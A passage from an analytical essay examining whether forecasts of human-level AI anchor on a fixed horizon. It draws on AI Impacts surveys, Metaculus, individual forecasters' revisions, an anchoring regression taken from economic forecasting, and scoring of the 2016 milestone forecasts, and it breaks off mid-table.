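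Muehlhauser also found that the second wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow area. After about 1973, few experts discussed HLMI as a medium-term possibility. The collection has only three predictions of it between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on extrapolating computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's. With so few predictions over two decades, the collection can't show that experts "always" said twenty years.

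Asking people directly avoids some of this selection, and two sets of answers from AI researchers, forty years apart, are surprisingly similar. Michie's respondents in 1972 gave a median of fifty years, or 2022. The AI researchers Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012, excluding those working on AGI, gave a median of 2062, also about fifty years away. The predicted date moved forty years in about forty years, which is a slope of 1, and the horizon was more than twice as long as the one in the joke. But Kruel and Michie asked different questions of different kinds of people, and Michie's median is rough because his respondents had few options to choose from.

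## How forecasts have moved since 2016

AI Impacts offers a cleaner comparison, because it has asked AI researchers nearly the same question about HLMI four times since 2016. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results. The dates below are when the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance.

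| Survey | HLMI: date | HLMI: horizon | Full automation of labour: date | Full automation of labour: horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 | 120 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 74 years |

Dividing each change in the predicted date by the time between surveys gives the date slopes:

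| Interval | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | −0.2 | 4.6 |
| 2022 to 2023 | −10 | −38 |
| 2023 to December 2024 | −4 | −15 |

If the forecast horizon were fixed, every slope in the table would be 1, and none of the six is close to that. If AI researchers had kept their 2016 horizon of 45 years, their forecast in the latest survey would have been 2069, which is 27 years later than their actual forecast of 2042.

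From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI forecast looks more like a fixed date than a fixed horizon. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, an early report of the 2022 results, Grace (2022) gave the date as 2059 and said that the timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016. Six of those years had passed between the surveys, so the date itself moved only about two years earlier. But the forecast for full automation, which should arrive at about the same time as HLMI, moved 28 years later over the same period. The HLMI date may therefore have stayed steady partly by chance.

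### The fall between 2022 and 2023

Grace and colleagues tested whether the thirteen-year fall could be due to sampling error. They compared the two years' answers to the fixed-probabilities question using Yuen's test, which discards the most extreme values before comparing averages. The difference was significant for HLMI (p = 0.0001) and for full automation (p = 0.0052). The mix of question versions doesn't explain the fall either. In 2023, even the version that produces longer horizons gave 34 years, compared with 37 for both versions combined in 2022.

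Between 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts expanded its survey from researchers who had published in two conferences (738 responses) to those who had published in six venues (2,778 responses). Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the expansion probably made little difference to the results.

Respondents' backgrounds could matter more. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, people with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than people with one from North America, and Zhang and colleagues found the Asian group's horizons 49% shorter in 2019. If the two groups' horizons were 25 and 50 years, and the Asian group grew from 30% to 50% of the sample, the average horizon would fall from 42.5 to 37.5 years without anyone changing their mind. This five-year drop is as large as the move in the predicted date between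 2023 and 2024. To produce the thirteen-year fall this way, the Asian group's share would have to rise by more than 50 percentage points in fifteen months, which is hard to believe.

Forecasts of narrower milestones moved in the same direction, but by much less. Of 32 tasks in both surveys, respondents in 2023 gave earlier dates for 21 and later dates for 11, and the average date moved one year earlier, compared with thirteen years for HLMI. Most of the tasks were less than ten years away to begin with, so the changes are closer in proportion. A task eight years away in 2022 would, with its date one year earlier, be about six years away in 2023, a reduction of a quarter, while the HLMI horizon fell by a little over a third. These reductions are fairly consistent with respondents shortening their expectations in proportion to the wait.

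Of the 18 tasks in the original 2016 survey, 15 had later forecast dates in the newer surveys. Some of that was unavoidable, because AI Impacts kept every task on the list, even those AI had arguably done already, and a respondent in 2022 could not predict that a task would become feasible in 2020.

For the latest survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the surveyors think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues that supply the addresses. If company researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, as seems likely, the surveys have been losing some of the respondents who expect it soonest, and so understate how far opinion in the field has moved.

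### The same people, three years apart

Unlike these surveys, a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues followed individuals over time. They wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey, received 84 responses, and could match 49 to a usable forecast from 2016. Those 49 people saw the same definition of HLMI and the same version of the question both times.

| Respondents | 2016 | 2019 | Approximate date slope |
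|---|---|---|---|
| The same 49 people | 2062 | 2076 | 4 |
| Everyone in 2016, a new sample in 2019 | 2058 | 2060 | 0.6 |

The second row gives the 2016 survey's forecast as 2058 instead of 2061 because Zhang and colleagues recalculated it with their own method of combining answers. The people who answered twice postponed HLMI by fourteen years, and their horizon grew from 46 years to 57, even though the second row shows almost no change.

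With only 49 people, the change isn't statistically significant, and a true slope of 1 is quite possible. Those who answered again were less likely to have studied in Asia than those who didn't (14% against 29%), which may help explain why their first forecast was slightly later than the full 2016 sample's, but not why their forecast changed. The new sample was asked to forecast an easier target, so its slope reflects changes in both opinion and definition.

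Forecasts for some specific tasks changed a lot between 2016 and 2019. The 2016 respondents gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, while new respondents in 2019 gave it an even chance by 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that respondents were reacting to transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The new respondents apparently took the progress in language seriously but didn't expect it to bring human-level AI any closer. They may have been stubborn, or they may have reasonably believed that writing was never the main obstacle.

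### A larger panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could eventually settle the question that data from 49 people could not. The institute surveys the panel every month on different subjects, and collected AGI dates between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts gave a median date of 2050, which was 24 years away, and the superforecasters gave 2047, which was 21 years away.

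Those horizons are very close to the joke, but they are only one measurement. Adding them to the AI Impacts series would also be a mistake, because the respondents, the definition and the assumption about 2100 all changed. The forecast would appear to move from 2042 in December 2024 to 2050 in spring 2026, a date slope of about 6.

When the institute repeats the question, rounding will probably hide small revisions at first. In 2027, experts who kept a fixed date would give an answer only one year earlier than experts who kept a fixed horizon. By 2031 the gap would be five years, with answers of 2050 for a fixed date and 2055 for a fixed horizon.

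The wording will also need care because the question is about when the panel will agree that AGI exists. A panel member could revise the date after changing their mind about their colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute has already had to correct one report over a question of this kind. According to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*, the report originally gave 23% as the probability of a "rapid" scenario for AI in 2030. In the corrected version, 23% is the share of panel members that the average expert expects to say AI in 2030 most closely matches that scenario.

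A nearer milestone in the same survey already contains a hint of something odd. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes with 80% success. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Forecasting Research Institute reports these median forecasts:

| Group | Longest task by the end of 2026 | Year AI reaches eight hours |
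|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that rate AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert said 2030. The experts may have expected progress to slow, and the two medians may not come from the same people. Some experts may also have chosen 2030 because it is a round date. That would be anchoring on a year rather than a horizon, and it would produce a slope near 0 as time passed.

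On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a much stronger model to its results. With monthly surveys, the institute will often poll its members shortly before and after such announcements, which makes it easier to see what they respond to.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time. In late July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed community forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", about two and six years away. If someone quotes the first question one year and the second the next, forecasts will appear to have moved back about four years even if no forecaster changed their prediction.

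The Metaculus community's forecast moved later between 2025 and 2026, according to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which charts the forecasts of Metaculus and fourteen individuals and organisations since 2023. Around 1,800 people have answered the first Metaculus question and around 1,900 the second. Different people take part at different times, so a change in the community's date can mean that regular forecasters revised their views or that newcomers disagreed with them.

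### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Individual forecasters' records don't have that problem. By January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their median forecasts for AGI later by several years, but they have since moved them earlier.

Newspapers exaggerated the first change by comparing different statistics and different people's forecasts. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying the *Guardian*, reported in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* that the forecast for AI that can program by itself had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, with superintelligence in 2034. AI Futures Project had considered 2027 the most likely year, but its members' medians were later. The group complained that several newspapers had compared this older "most likely" year with newer medians, and had attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast that the group's website calculated from Lifland's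 assumptions.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A significant part of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before then.

By April 2026 both men had moved their forecasts earlier again, which FutureSearch attributes to rapid progress at the AI company Anthropic. In August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) said the group's timelines had shortened slightly. Kokotajlo then gave an even chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. By the group's definition, this will exist once a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

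The forecast changed in less than three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, posted on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, said they all now expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. According to Ord, Kokotajlo had earlier that year given only a 28% chance of much the same achievement by January 2029.

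Their main reason was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

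In 2025 the forecasters moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. Both times, one of the main reasons was how much AI speeds up AI research. They seem to have been following evidence on something they had already said mattered, but this doesn't show that they adjusted by the right amount. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, and METR's range is wide. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Extrapolating from workers' own reports of AI's effect on their productivity gave mid-2028.

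### Company leaders and "two or three years"

Critics often accuse the heads of AI companies of promising AGI in two or three years, whatever the year. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that it could be as little as one or two years away, but again that it might take considerably longer. His earliest date moved from 2026 to 2027 or 2028 in fifteen months, a slope of roughly 0.8 to 1.6 forecast years per calendar year.

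The charge fits these two statements, though both describe how soon powerful AI might come, not the date by which Amodei thinks it is as likely as not to arrive. Anthropic as a company has been more definite, predicting powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that at around 6%. The author gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but wishes it were more precise. Without a precise description of the event, Anthropic could later change the date or the definition, and outsiders would struggle to tell which had changed.

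OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI was still aiming for that month, so the slope over those eleven months is 0. However, the date is a target rather than a forecast, and a company has reasons to keep a target that its staff privately doubt.

A few statements can't establish a habit when the horizons are this short, because "one or two years" covers a range as wide as the change we are trying to measure. Pushing a date back by a year is also a proportionally much larger revision for someone who expected AI in two years than for someone who expected it in forty.

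### News, mood or a different sample

A different sample can easily produce a different date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, many of them early in AI careers and worried about AI's risks. Half the group expected HLMI by 2030. AI researchers surveyed at about the same time, in December 2024, gave 2042. That twelve-year difference is nearly as large as the fall in the AI Impacts forecast between 2022 and 2023.

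Sampling can't explain why the same named people changed their forecasts, and they mostly moved in the same direction at about the same time. On FutureSearch's chart, most forecasters moved their forecasts earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, several moved theirs later and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. FutureSearch rounded the forecasts to four dates and stretched its definition of AGI to include some of them, so the timing is approximate, but the shared direction is clear.

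Shared news and shared mood would both produce this pattern, and they often occur together. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, thousands of people signed public letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Reading the letters might have shortened a respondent's forecast as much as seeing what ChatGPT could do, even though the letters were mostly evidence about what other people thought.

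There is better reason to attribute the 2026 changes in forecasts to news about AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous eighteen months and found that nearly every group except company leaders had expected slower progress. Forecasters who learn that they underestimated progress should usually move their dates earlier. It is harder to tell why forecasters moved their dates later in 2025. Antena 3 quotes Malcolm Murray, a specialist in AI risk management, as saying that many people did so as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were. That was a real observation about the technology, but people could also have picked it up from one another.

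FutureSearch's post describes another sign of trouble. Its author felt fairly sure which way the next revision would go, when the direction should be unpredictable. If that feeling is common, forecasters are adjusting too little each time, which would mean they are anchored on their own previous forecasts. The AI Impacts dates also moved earlier twice in a row, as we would expect if this were true, though two moves are very little evidence and different people answered each time.

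A pull toward twenty years is harder to find. Under the weighted-average model, the anchor weight w can't exceed H/K, the stated horizon divided by the anchor, because the horizon that a forecaster's evidence supports can't be negative. Kokotajlo's horizon in early 2026 was about four years, so his weight on a twenty-year anchor could be at most about 0.2. The AI researchers of December 2024 had a horizon of 18 years, so their limit is 0.9, which rules out almost nothing. If their weight was 0.5 throughout, their reading of the evidence supported a horizon of seventy years in 2016 and only sixteen in 2024.

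The 18-year horizon in the December 2024 survey is still within the 15-to-25-year range that Sarma and colleagues call a bias. But it had fallen from 24 years in fourteen months, and at that rate it would drop below 15 within another year. AI researchers answered the survey before the delays of 2025 and the reversals of 2026, so we can't tell from it whether their horizon kept falling or settled near twenty years.

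## Testing for anchoring with forecasts that have come due

Changes in forecast dates can't show how strongly forecasters are anchored, because nobody can observe the horizon that their evidence supports. But if that evidence is right on average, the time an event actually takes can stand in for that horizon. Although HLMI forecasts can't be scored yet, surveyors have also asked about narrower milestones, and AI has reached some of them.

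### A test from economic forecasting

Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, studied forecasts of ten monthly US statistics, such as retail sales and consumer confidence. The forecasts came from Money Market Services, which surveyed professional forecasters before each release. The abstract gives the period as 1990–2006, but the series start between 1992 and 1996.

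Campbell and Sharpe suspected that forecasters anchored on recently published figures. Suppose last month's consumer confidence index was 100 and the evidence now supports 110. A forecaster with an anchor weight of 0.4 would say 106. On average the index would come in at 110, which is four points above the forecast, while the forecast was six points above the anchor. The error is therefore two-thirds of the gap between forecast and anchor, and the ratio is the same whether the evidence points up or down. The regression estimates that ratio, g:

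A − F = g(F − L) + e

A is the published value, F is the average forecast, L is the earlier value that serves as the anchor, and e is the unpredictable part of the error. The ratio depends only on the anchor weight, since g = w/(1 − w), and it is 0 when there is no anchoring. For L, Campbell and Sharpe tried both the previous month's value and the average of the previous three months. These are some of the results for whichever fitted better:

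| Statistic | g | Implied anchor weight (w) | Share of variation in errors explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer confidence | 0.71 | 0.42 | 12% |
| New home sales | 0.53 | 0.35 | 5% |
| Durable goods orders | 0.49 | 0.33 | 13% |
| Retail sales | 0.25 | 0.20 | 25% |
| Industrial production | 0.14 | 0.12 | 7% |

In eight of the ten series, g was significantly above zero. Core inflation, one of the two exceptions, was hard to test because the average forecast was 0.2% in about two-thirds of the months.

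Because the anchor changes every month, F and L could be given separate coefficients as a further check. Anchoring implies that these coefficients will be equal in size and opposite in sign. For consumer confidence they were 0.76 and −0.74. Only core inflation clearly failed this check.

Campbell and Sharpe then tested whether anchoring in the forecasts misled bond traders. They split each forecast error into the part that anchoring predicted and the remainder, and compared both with the change in US Treasury yields from five minutes before the release to ten minutes after it. An unpredictable surprise of typical size in consumer confidence moved the two-year yield by 1.69 hundredths of a percentage point, while a predictable one of the same size moved it by 0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero. The predictable part had no significant effect for any statistic, so traders seem to have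 corrected for the bias. In three of eight comparisons, however, the data were too imprecise to show that the two effects differed. Stock traders may be less careful, since *Exceeding Expectations* (Birz, Dutta and Yu, 2015) found a similar bias in the forecasts but reported that the stock market does not correct for it.

Hess and Orbe (2011), in *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts?*, dispute that a positive g shows bias. They repeated the test on 23 series and found a significant g in 18, two of them negative. They then used each estimate to correct the next forecast, relying only on data available at the time. The correction significantly improved the forecasts in two series and significantly worsened them in two others. They argue that forecasters know more than the past values of a series, and that this extra knowledge produces a positive g without bias.

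That explanation is weaker than it sounds. In Hess and Orbe's formula, extra information raises g only if forecasters respond to it too little, which is what anchoring means here, whatever its cause. If they made full use of the information, their errors would be unrelated to it. The failed corrections are a more serious problem. A stable habit should be correctable, but the estimate of g for consumer confidence ranged from −0.31 to 1.43 depending on the ten-year span of data.

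Even a stable g doesn't prove a mental bias. Campbell and Sharpe point out that forecasters may have professional reasons to stay close to a number everyone knows.

### The regression for AI milestones

For AI, the realised horizon, A, is the number of years from the forecast to the milestone's arrival. If the evidence is right on average, A = H* + e. Solving the anchoring equation for H* gives:

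H* = (H − wK)/(1 − w)

Substituting this into A − H and simplifying gives:

A − H = g(H − K) + e, where g = w/(1 − w)

Suppose K is 20 years and g is 0.5, so that w is 1/3. For a forecast of 8 years, the expected error is 0.5 × (8 − 20) = −6, so the milestone should arrive after 2 years. For a forecast of 30 years, the expected error is 0.5 × (30 − 20) = 5, so the milestone should arrive after 35 years. Anchored forecasters therefore overestimate the time to near milestones and underestimate the time to distant ones.

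Economists can look up an anchor such as last month's retail sales, but the anchor K for AI forecasts is unpublished, so it has to be estimated by regression. Regressing the errors on the horizons, A − H = c + gH + e, gives an intercept c equal to −gK, so K = −c/g. In the example, the intercept is −10 and the slope g is 0.5, so the anchor is 10/0.5 = 20 years.

The intercept also helps to distinguish anchoring from simple optimism. If every milestone takes twice as long as forecast, then A − H = H, so g is 1 even without anchoring. But the intercept is 0, which puts K at zero years. Evidence of anchoring on a conventional number therefore requires both a positive g and a K near that number.

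K is easy to get wrong when g is small. If an unexpected breakthrough in the example brought every milestone forward by two years, the intercept would be −12 and the estimate of K would be 24 instead of 20. If g were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same two years would move the estimate from 20 to 40.

The regression needs forecasts of many milestones. Even a thousand forecasts of a single milestone would not help, because A is the same for all of them. Each extra year in a forecast then makes A − H one year smaller, so g is exactly −1 whatever the respondents were thinking.

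### Why a g of zero is ambiguous

Random error in the forecasts pushes g down. Suppose two milestones each take 10 years, but random error leads forecasters to predict 6 years for one and 14 for the other. The short forecast is 4 years too early and the long one 4 years too late, so g is −1. Random error makes short forecasts too short and long ones too long, which is the opposite of what anchoring does.

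When both are present they partly cancel. If s is the share of the variation in stated horizons that comes from random error, the regression will on average give:

measured g = (w − s)/(1 − w)

| Anchor weight (w) | Share of random error (s) | Measured g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1/3 | −0.33 |

If g is clearly positive, the pull toward the anchor must outweigh the random error, and the true w is at least as large as the estimate implies. A g of zero could mean perfect forecasts, or an anchor weight of 1/3 hidden by an equal share of noise. A negative g doesn't rule out anchoring either.

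Unexpectedly fast progress has a similar effect. If every milestone arrives in half the time the evidence supported, forecasters with no anchor and no random error will have a g of −0.5. With an anchor weight of 1/3, the measured g is still negative, at −0.25.

Averaging can push g the other way. Suppose half the respondents know that a milestone is two years away, and the other half know nothing about it and give ten years, the average for milestones in general. The average answer is six years, which is four years too late, even though everyone used what they knew. Across many milestones, the average answers would then look anchored on ten years. It is therefore safer to test individual answers, but published scores of AI forecasts usually rely on medians.

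### Milestones that have not arrived

An analyst who scores only the milestones that have arrived will make forecasts look too late. If 100 milestones each have a constant hazard and a median wait of ten years, forecasters who say "ten years" for all of them are correct. About 38 of the milestones will arrive within seven years, with an average wait of 3.2 years. Scored at that point, the forecasts for those 38 will look nearly seven years too late on average.

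This selection also biases g toward −1. A milestone scored after seven years can't have taken longer than that, so the error A − H can't exceed 7 − H. That ceiling falls by one year for each extra year in the forecast.

Survival analysis avoids the problem by including the unresolved (or "censored") milestones. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For a milestone that has arrived, it uses the probability of arrival at that time. For one that hasn't, it uses the probability of waiting at least this long. If a median forecast of ten years is correct and the hazard is constant, the milestone has a 62% chance of still being unreached after seven years. If milestones arrive in half the forecast time, the chance is only 38%. Each outstanding milestone is therefore evidence against the claim that the forecast dates were too late.

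With a constant hazard, the average wait is the total years spent waiting, including for milestones that haven't arrived, divided by the number of arrivals. Multiplying by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) converts this average to a median. In the imaginary example, the total is 38 × 3.2 + 62 × 7 ≈ 556 years, or 14.6 per arrival, which gives a median of about ten years, as it should.

### The 2016 milestones

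The best data for this test come from the first AI Impacts survey, the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. It asked machine-learning researchers when 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, would be feasible for AI. Each of the 352 respondents saw a random subset of the questions.

Levermore (2023) scored the median answers in February 2023. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that respondents had expected about 9. He scored the individual forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the milestone was reached, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

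| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Actual median forecasts | 0.21 |
| Every milestone 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| Every milestone 1.5 times later | 0.27 |
| Every milestone 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every milestone 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Forecasts shuffled at random among milestones | 0.31 |

Levermore concluded that the respondents did fairly well and had no overall lean toward early or late dates. But their score of 0.21 is barely better than the 0.22 they would have got by giving all 32 milestones the same 28% chance, which is the 9 expected arrivals divided by 32. Levermore's method made the respondents look somewhat worse than they were, because he rounded each probability down to the nearest one they had given. Even so, they seem to have been much better at predicting how many milestones AI would reach than which ones. Progress was faster than they expected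 in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

Whether a milestone has been reached is partly a matter of opinion. In an edit to *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a copy of the same analysis, Levermore raised his score for the forecasts from 0.19 to 0.21 after changing his mind about two milestones. He counted the high-school history essay as unreached. A reader who asked a history teacher to mark one of ChatGPT's essays reported a 5 out of 9, a solid pass but below the high grade the milestone required.

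In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a June 2023 review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Alexander counted the essay as reached and listed the year in which each of 11 milestones was reached. He found that the 2016 respondents had placed six milestones too early and six too late, and called their accuracy "mind-boggling". He seems to have counted anything within a year of the forecast as on time. By the exact dates in his table, six milestones came earlier than forecast and nine came later or were overdue.

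Neither count is a fair comparison, because a milestone forecast for 2026 could already have been early by 2023 but couldn't yet have been late. Eleven milestones had forecast dates of 2023 or earlier. If the medians were good, about half should have arrived by their dates, but only two did. Three more arrived late, and six still hadn't arrived. By this measure, the respondents were too optimistic about the milestones they thought were closest.

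No one appears to have published the anchoring regression for AI milestones, but Alexander's dates allow a rough version. For the 11 milestones that had arrived, g is about −0.85. The selection just described would produce a strongly negative value in almost any case, so this says little about the forecasters. Survival analysis of all 32 is more informative:

| Median forecast | Milestones | Arrived by 2023 | Estimated median wait |
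|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 years (average 5) | 11 | 5 | 8 to 10 years |
| 8 to 10 years (average 10) | 17 | 6 | 9 to 13 years |
| 20 to 50 years | 4 | 0 | Too few data |

The longer estimates assume a constant hazard. For example, the first group had five arrivals in 69 years of waiting, which gives a median of 69/5 × ln 2 ≈ 9.6 years. The shorter estimates assume a hazard that rises in proportion to the time already waited, which is closer to the respondents' own forecasts. For many tasks, they gave a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 15 or 20.

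The second group's forecast is almost five years longer than the first's, but its estimated wait is only one to three years longer. That implies a g of about −0.7 if the hazard rises and −0.3 if it is constant. Both estimates rest on 11 arrivals, five of which came from a single product, ChatGPT, so neither is precise enough to rule out zero or even a moderately positive value.

Still, the results don't resemble anchoring. If forecasters were pulled up toward ten or twenty years, they would be expected to have given the nearest milestones too much time, but they gave too little. The pattern looks more like random error, which fits the respondents' weak sense of which milestones would come first. Some of the overdue milestones may also be feasible already, since the survey asked what would be feasible and companies may not have bothered to try. Three of the six are video games, including Angry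 Birds.

If the respondents had a conventional number for milestones, it was probably ten years. Fifteen of the 32 medians are exactly ten years and only one is twenty, though rounding could produce much of the cluster at ten. The shortest median, three years for winning the World Series of Poker, also limits any shared weight on twenty years. Because w can't exceed H/K, that weight could be at most 3/20, or 0.15.

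The longest forecasts may eventually provide the clearest evidence. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics competition in 35 years, by 2051, and to prove publishable new theorems in 50 years, by 2066. Forecasters anchored on ten or twenty years should have placed these milestones too early. In 2022, new respondents gave 2027 and 2037 instead. If those dates are closer to the truth, the 2016 forecasts were more than twenty years too late, and g would fall further. Both gradings stop in 2023, so updating them could change the estimates a great deal.

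### The same questions in 2022

AI Impacts repeated the 32 questions in summer 2022. Alexander found that nine milestones had arrived earlier than the new respondents forecast and none had arrived on time or later. No milestone could have arrived on time or late by June 2023, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024.

The arrivals still suggest that the forecasts were too late. AI had reached three of the nine milestones before the survey began, including poker in 2019, which the median respondent placed in 2027. The other six arrived within about a year. Even if each of the 29 remaining milestones had a 10% chance of arriving that soon, we would expect only about three to do so. But ChatGPT accounted for five of the six, so this is closer to one surprise than to six. Alexander's grading is also inconsistent, because his table for 2022 omits two milestones, on video and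 speech transcription, that his table for 2016 counts as reached.

The forecasts also predicted the order of arrival poorly. Alexander puts the correlation between the expected and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2.

He suspects that the 2016 respondents were lucky. If people always say "six years" about a problem that seems hard but not impossible, and AI solves it in 2023, the 2016 forecast is off by only one year, while the same forecast made in 2022 is off by five. A good score on one survey therefore doesn't rule out a fixed horizon.

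The forecast dates moved about half as far as this explanation requires. The median milestone's date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys, a date slope of 0.5. The mean moved only one year, because three milestones moved 14 to 29 years earlier. An unbiased forecaster might also have a slope of 0.5 after a few disappointing years, as in the example with equal chances for every date from 2030 to 2060. But Alexander's dates suggest that the years before the 2022 survey weren't especially disappointing, and the respondents had apparently missed some of the progress.

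### Forecasts of scores instead of dates

In other studies, forecasters predicted how well AI would perform by a given date. These forecasts don't estimate a horizon, so they can't show a pull toward twenty years, but they show the direction of the forecasters' errors.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made between June and October 2022. It scores 38 questions on AI and other risks that had been settled by mid-2025, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, language models scored significantly higher than participants had expected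 on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The experts had given these three results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

The institute also has one result about a date, from a separate study of AI and epidemics with 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't cross a critical threshold until 2030 or later, but it did so in early 2025. A pull toward a longer conventional horizon would produce an error in this direction, but so would simply underestimating the technology, and we can't tell from a single milestone which one caused it.

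Epoch AI examined forecasts by 421 people for the end of 2025, comparing the median forecast with the result for each question. The people in this group, many of whom expected HLMI by 2030, came much closer:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
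| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

They overestimated progress on one benchmark, were almost exactly right on two and underestimated it on the other two. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference wasn't significant. They did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

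Epoch AI suggests that the survey may have anchored respondents' revenue forecasts. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure can explain only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives just $19.2 billion.

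These forecasts do allow a version of Campbell and Sharpe's original regression, with the benchmark score at the time of the forecast as the anchor. For the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the regression without an intercept gives a g of about 0.17, or an anchor weight of 0.15. OpenAI's o3 model raised two of the starting scores during the survey, and with the higher scores g is 0.35 and the weight is 0.26. Four benchmarks are far too few to establish either figure.

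More benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so anchoring on the current score always makes forecasts too low, just as underestimating the pace of progress does. Economic statistics, by contrast, rise and fall, so anchoring on last month's value makes forecasts too low in some months and too high in others.

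## Separating anchoring from knowledge of the field's pace

On benchmarks, anchoring on the current score and underestimating the pace of progress lead to the same errors. To separate them, we need to know what forecasters believe about the pace. A forecaster who works from the pace of the field should give longer horizons for harder milestones, shorten them when progress speeds up, and name dates that agree with their own estimate of the pace. An anchored forecaster's dates should also respond to difficulty, changes in progress, and their own estimate of the pace, but too weakly.

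With an anchor of 20 years and a weight of 0.6, the weighted-average model becomes H = 12 + 0.4H*, which gives these answers:

| Target | Horizon the evidence supports | Forecaster who knows the pace | Anchored forecaster |
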